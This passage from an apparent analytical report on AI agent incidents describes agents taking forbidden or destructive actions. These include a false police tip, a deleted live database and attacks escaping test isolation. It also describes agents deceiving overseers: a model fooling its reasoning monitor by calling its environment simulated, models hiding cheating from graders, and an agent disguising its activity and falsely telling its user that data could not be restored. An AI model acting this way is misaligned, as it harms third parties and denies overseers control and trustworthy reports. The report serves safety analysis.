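Anthropic then checked whether its other safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The cyberattack filters used with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and auto mode would have blocked two. A new set of monitors that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claim to be in a simulation misled the monitor too. The agent and its monitor would have made the same mistake without sharing a software fault.

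In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true here. Anthropic has added live monitoring and now sets requirements for partners that test unreleased models without the usual filters. It also paused some training and cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

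### A false tip to the police

In a much simpler task, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used the police tip form to report a sighting it had made up.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model had to judge whether a false tip was destructive, and no other safeguard stopped the tip. A rule that blocked all form submissions would have prevented it without requiring that judgement.

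The tip ended up as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic found it in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

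Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude ran commands on an outside server, obtained restricted data or got around the limits of its web tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the earlier incidents.

### A deployed agent that deleted a database

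The law firm Lowenstein points out in *For the General Counsel* that the incidents OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed up to early August all occurred in evaluations, not in ordinary commercial use. But ordinary agents can also do serious damage.

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent could change live data while developing the application, so little besides the instruction protected the records. After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that the records could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and announced that the company would automatically separate development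 databases from live ones.

In this case, the agent had more access than its job required, as in the database example used throughout this report. Nobody had relaxed a safeguard for a test. The recovery worked because it did not depend on what the agent said was possible.

### Why layers failed together

| Incident | Safeguards relaxed on purpose | What failed | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
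| Early reading of settings | None | The timing of consent | Reports of the flaws |
| Approved destination | None | Egress control | A report from outside |
| Deceived employee | None | The employee's judgement, training and monitoring | It was an exercise |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Cyberattack filters, product instructions and reviewer | Isolation and the response to alerts | Hugging Face cut off access |
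| AISI | Cyberattack filters and internet limits | The model's training | The project's maintainer |
| Anthropic's partner tests | Cyberattack filters | Network isolation | In one case, the agent stopped |
| Police tip | None reported | Instructions and monitoring | The tip ended up as spam |
| Replit | None | Instructions | The ability to restore data |

At OpenAI and in Anthropic's partner tests, the agents ran without filters, which seemed acceptable because the environment was supposed to contain them. When the isolation failed, the filters that might have stopped the attacks were off. The IAEA's advisers had warned against this reasoning in nuclear plants. If isolation fails in 1% of runs and a filter would miss 10% of the attacks that follow, switching off the filter lets through ten times as many attacks, even if the isolation is unchanged.

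The package server was more literally a common cause, because agents used it both to reach the internet and to share what they had learned, and many had the same login for it. OpenAI's repairs in early July fixed particular flaws but left agents with access to the server, and the next flaw the agents found had much the same effect.

Other safeguards failed together because they relied on the same false information. The deceived employee's request misled the safeguards that defer to the user, and Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitor that read it. An egress control or file permission that didn't depend on what the user or the agent claimed would not have had this weakness.

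Even so, the incidents had different causes. Lowenstein warns that treating them as one problem would lead to the wrong remedies. For example, cutting off direct internet access would probably have prevented AISI's incident, but OpenAI's agents already had no direct access.

### Who noticed first

Automatic rules blocked some actions but did not give the operator the first alert in any of these cases. Monitors raised the alarm at AISI and repeatedly at OpenAI, where a team had already seen some of the behaviour in May. Outsiders reported Cowork's flaw, and Lemkin discovered the deletion at Replit. Anthropic found the false tip and its partner-test incidents by searching old transcripts.

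Detection took from about three days at AISI to roughly seven months for the incident involving Opus 4.6. AISI staff contained the activity within an hour of the alert, which shows the value of a quick response. But three days had already passed by then, and the maintainer's refusal mattered more to the outcome.

That maintainer, Hugging Face's staff and whatever treated the police tip as spam were all outside the original operators' safeguards. An operator should not count such protection as one of its own layers, because it cannot control whether that protection will be there next time.

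### The part played by penalties

No penalty clearly restrained an agent in these incidents. The agents that came closest to facing one tried to avoid it. When someone publicly challenged Mythos 5's malicious code in the AISI test, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Leibo and colleagues attributed this weakness in sanctions to a lack of identity friction.

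OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to alter their outputs to hide cheating from automated graders. These attempts did not affect the logs that the graders and monitors relied on, and OpenAI found little sign that the models tried to deceive human reviewers. A lower score is a kind of penalty, and the prospect of one seems to have encouraged the models to hide their cheating. However, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its four partner-test incidents.

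Information about what was authorised sometimes worked better. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it lacked permission. Mythos 5 was less responsive and stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Neither model was threatened, so both results are evidence about obedience and caution rather than deterrence.

Incident reports show that some agents caused serious harm with no effective penalty to stop them. They cannot establish that penalties never work, because an agent deterred by a penalty would not have caused an incident, so the reports under-represent successful deterrence.

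Penalties are more likely to influence the organisations than the agents. The Record reports that the incidents raised questions about liability and about what companies should have to disclose. Police criticism and public embarrassment may have encouraged Anthropic to restrict its tests, although the company also had safety reasons to do so. But a company that expects punishment for reporting an incident may look less hard for the next one.

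### What the reports leave out

Most of these accounts come from organisations that kept detailed logs and chose to publish their findings. A developer with many reported incidents may therefore have better records than its competitors rather than worse agents. Companies also have reasons to emphasise that they were running special tests, even when they were.

Outside investigations may cover only part of an incident. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its incident, but only the events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the alert on 19 July, so it covers the agents' behaviour during the main attack better than the company's response.

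Early accounts can also be wrong. On 30 July, Anthropic attributed its first three incidents mainly to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly described its environment as a simulation. Six weeks later, after closer study, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased and that the company should not have taken Claude's statements at face value.

Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, also missed the Opus 4.6 incident. In a second search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts drawn from about 481 million. This search found no further cases as serious, but the false police tip came to light only later that month. Searches like these can find only the kinds of behaviour their designers chose to look for.

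The figures are also unsuitable for estimating how often deployed agents misbehave. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs (21%) in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope. A standard calculation would give a range of about 10% to 36%. It assumes that the runs were independent, but some later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left online.

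Near misses are the largest gap in incident reports. OpenAI's investigation uncovered a failed attempt on 8 May to get past the network limits, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. It also found that agents had replaced a trusted program in the package server with their own version, but found no evidence that anything had run it. Without the later breach, OpenAI might never have looked closely enough to find either, and most operators have had no such reason to search their logs.
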